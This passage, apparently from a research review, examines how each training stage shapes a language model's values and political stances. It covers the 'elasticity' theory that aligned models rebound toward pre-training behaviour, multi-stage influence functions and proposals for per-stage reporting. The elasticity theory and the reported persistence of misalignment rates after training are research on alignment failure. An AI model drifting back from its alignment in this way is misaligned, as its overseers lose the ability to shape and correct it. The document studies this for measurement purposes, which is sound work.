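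Comparing the same seven models before and after post-training gave mixed results. Separation for care rose considerably in Llama 3.1 8B, while Qwen2.5 7B lost separation on all five foundations. Separation measures what a model can tell apart, and a model may distinguish respect for authority from care very well without favouring either. The results therefore show that pre-training supplies the concepts, but they do not show that it also supplies the values.

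### Where the results conflict

Bhatia and colleagues find that supervised fine-tuning largely determines a model's stances, whereas Christian and colleagues find that differences between base models survive extensive later training. They disagree partly because they measured models differently. In Bhatia and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on WildChat mainly made answers more neutral, and fine-tuning on Alpaca made them more supportive, so these datasets may have changed how openly a model takes sides more than which side it prefers. Christian and colleagues compared rankings of single words, where a difference can persist even if it rarely affects a full answer. Bhatia and colleagues also left out pre-training, so they can compare only the stages of post-training.

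The results for reinforcement learning are harder to reconcile. PPO left stances on immigration unchanged in Bhatia and colleagues' test with contrasting answers, but GRPO removed most of the compassion in Seawell and colleagues' model. The algorithms, reward models, penalties and starting points all differed, and a model may lose a value through general damage more easily than it adopts a new one. Until someone varies these factors one at a time, a weight for reinforcement learning from one experiment can't be applied to another.

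### Drift back towards the pre-training distribution

Some researchers think pre-training measures deserve most of the weight because a model tends to return to its pre-trained behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. It has two parts: a pre-trained model resists change, and an aligned model rebounds towards its earlier behaviour when further training disturbs it.

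Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because text that the model predicts well needs fewer bits to store. A model of limited size can't compress every dataset perfectly, so it does best overall by favouring the larger ones. Suppose it has learned from a large pre-training set D₁ and a small alignment set D₂, and then gets a little unrelated data. Ji and colleagues derive that its fit to the two sets worsens at rates in the ratio

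(worsening on D₂) / (worsening on D₁) ∝ |D₁| / |D₂|,

where |D| is the size of a dataset. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the softer spring, which stands for the smaller dataset, stretches further. Dolma is about 16,000 times the size of OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, so by this rule a disturbance that barely affects what the model learned from Dolma could erase most of what it learned in fine-tuning.

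If size determines stiffness, it makes sense to weight each dataset by its size when computing a total, as in the first calculation above. The +0.48 would then describe the state OLMo 2 tends to return to, even if its present answers look different.

The argument has a gap, however, because the theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together and doesn't account for the order of training. In practice alignment data comes last, and a model that followed the theorem exactly would already favour the pre-training distribution before anything disturbed it. The theorem also gives only how fast the effect grows with size, not how large it is.

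Ji and colleagues report that in their experiments, fine-tuned models deteriorated quickly at first and more slowly as they approached the pre-training distribution. They found more elasticity in larger models and in models with more pre-training data. Other results are less favourable to weighting by size. Tice and colleagues' finished models kept roughly the same misalignment rates after further training on programming and multiple-choice tasks. In Seawell and colleagues' experiment, the kind of later data mattered a great deal.

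Liu and colleagues' models did rebound, but towards an early stage of post-training. Fine-tuning on the opposing group's answers flipped 62 to 83% of the relevant answers along the longer paths when later stages had reversed the first stage's preference, but only 25 to 28% when the first and final preferences agreed. The first stage used a small set of survey questions, so an early stage can have a lasting effect even if it is far smaller than a pre-training corpus.

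### Carrying influence through the stages

A researcher can also try to calculate how a change in pre-training would affect the model after the later stages, instead of assuming weights. The influence formula in the previous section covers a single stage. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) extended it to a model that is pre-trained and then fine-tuned. That version worked on an older kind of language model, with the pre-trained part frozen and a simple classifier on top. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* adapted it to models in which fine-tuning changes every parameter.

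The derivation assumes that fine-tuning looks for parameters that fit the new data while staying close to the pre-trained ones, θ_pt. It therefore minimises

L_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖²,

where L_ft is the fine-tuning loss and α sets the pull towards θ_pt. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

∇L_ft(θ) + α(θ − θ_pt) = 0.

If extra weight on a pre-training document moves θ_pt by a small amount d, the fine-tuned parameters must move by

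α (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ d

to keep the gradient at zero. H_ft is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and I is the identity matrix. The ordinary influence formula supplies d, and multiplying the result by the slope of the query gives the influence of the document on the finished model.

In one dimension, the factor is α / (curvature + α). With α = 1, a direction that the fine-tuning data constrains strongly, with a curvature of 4, keeps 20% of the change from pre-training, while a direction with a curvature of 0.1 keeps 91%. Fine-tuning thus overwrites most of the earlier change in directions that its own data constrains strongly and leaves the change in other directions mostly intact. This is one possible reason why programming data had so little effect on compassion.

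With α = 0.1 instead, the two shares drop to 2% and 50%. The researchers choose α themselves, because real fine-tuning usually has no such pull and they add it afterwards to make the calculation possible. The published formula also omits the factor α in front. This doesn't affect the ranking of pre-training documents against one another, which is the formula's purpose. It would affect a total across stages, because α determines how much a pre-training document counts relative to a fine-tuning document.

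The multi-stage version did better than the single-stage one on a test that traces facts back to the training text. The largest model in the paper, dolly-v2-3b, has 3 billion parameters and appears only in case studies. To save computation, the researchers scored only pre-training documents that resembled the query in meaning. This is a serious restriction for values, since a document on another subject would never get a score. The method covers just one pre-training stage and one fine-tuning stage. Preference training would need its own loss in the formula, and reinforcement learning fits badly because the text it trains on changes as the model does.

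Unrolled differentiation, which Bae and colleagues developed for this purpose in 2024, does without the assumption that each stage reaches a minimum. It follows a small change through every training step. If a document shifts the parameters by d at one step, then after the next step the shift is

(I − ηH) d,

where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the loss at that step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each step keeps 80% of the shift, and after ten steps 11% is left. With a curvature of 0.1, 90% is left. The order of the data and the learning rate both enter the calculation directly, and moving from one stage to the next only changes the loss that supplies H. The price is that the exact calculation needs the state of the model at every step, which is out of reach for a large model, so practical versions have to approximate whole stretches of training at once.

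### When one total would mean something

A total is meaningful if it predicts something. With four stages, a developer could try

f = a + w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + w₃B₃ + w₄B₄,

where f is the model's score on a query, such as the share of honest answers to a fixed set of questions, and B₁ to B₄ are the balances of the four datasets. The weights have to come from training runs in which the developer changes the balances separately. They apply to that query only, and only while the recipe (the methods, their order, the learning rates and the amounts of data) stays the same.

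Even then, the effects of the stages may not add up. Take an invented example with two stages and two versions of each dataset.

| Pre-training data | Original fine-tuning data | More honest fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% honest answers | 70% |
| More honest | 60% | 75% |

Improving both datasets gives 75% in this example, whereas additive effects would give 90%. Better pre-training data adds 20 points with the original fine-tuning set but only 5 with the improved one, so no single weight for pre-training fits both cases.

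The published results include stronger interactions than this. Tice and colleagues added misaligned examples throughout training, which made the base model worse but the finished model better, so the weight on those examples would change sign between the two. In Baines and colleagues' trading game, the same small share of contrary examples undid much more of the effect of mid-training in one version of the model than in the other.

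Liu and colleagues' grid of 11 starting mixtures and 11 final mixtures comes closest to the experiment a developer would need. But it covers only post-training, and even there its results require different weights for each path.

A full test with two versions of each of the four datasets produces 16 finished models but needs only two pre-training runs, because each model branches into two at every later stage. That gives 4 models after mid-training, 8 after fine-tuning and 16 after preference training. Repeating everything with a second random seed raises the number of pre-training runs to four. Each of Tice and colleagues' models cost roughly $35,000, so four runs at that price would cost about $140,000, plus the later stages. The developer should fit the weights on some of the combinations and use them to predict the results for the rest. If the prediction errors are larger than the difference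 between seeds, the total isn't valid even for this recipe.

Weights estimated on small models may also be wrong for large ones, because Minder and colleagues found that early exposure helped more as models and corpora grew.

### A separate figure for each stage

Reporting each stage separately requires no weights and lets each figure match how that stage uses its data. The next table does this for the left-right balance of OLMo 2, using Ceron and colleagues' counts without correcting for classifier error.

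| Stage | What the figure should describe | Balance | Partisan share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Tokens used in training | +0.47 (documents) | 5.8% |
| Mid-training | Tokens used in training | +0.51 (documents) | 7.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Answers only | +0.84 (whole conversations) | 1.6% |
| Preference optimisation | Stance of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one | no result | no result |
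| Reinforcement learning | Difference in reward between answers with different stances | no result | no result |

Developers could produce the missing figures fairly easily. For preference data, they could use a classifier to label the two answers in each pair separately, then report how often the chosen answer leans further left than the rejected one and how often further right. Bhatia and colleagues made a similar comparison for two standard datasets when investigating why DPO had changed so little. For reinforcement learning, developers could give the reward model left- and right-leaning answers of similar quality to the same prompts and report the average difference in score. OLMo 2's last stage mostly rewards correct mathematics, so the difference there may be close to zero, but a developer with a general reward model should expect it to inherit some lean from its base model.

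Developers should also measure the model after each training stage, using the same questions each time, and report the results alongside the figures for the data. These results show the combined effect of all the training so far, including changes from text that takes no stance. Ceron and colleagues could compare OLMo 2's stances before and after each step of post-training because its developers release the intermediate versions, but the researchers could not do this for Falcon 2 or Pythia. For any dataset that a model wrote or labelled, the developer should name that model and report its score on the same questions, since its leanings may pass to the new model even through answers about arithmetic.
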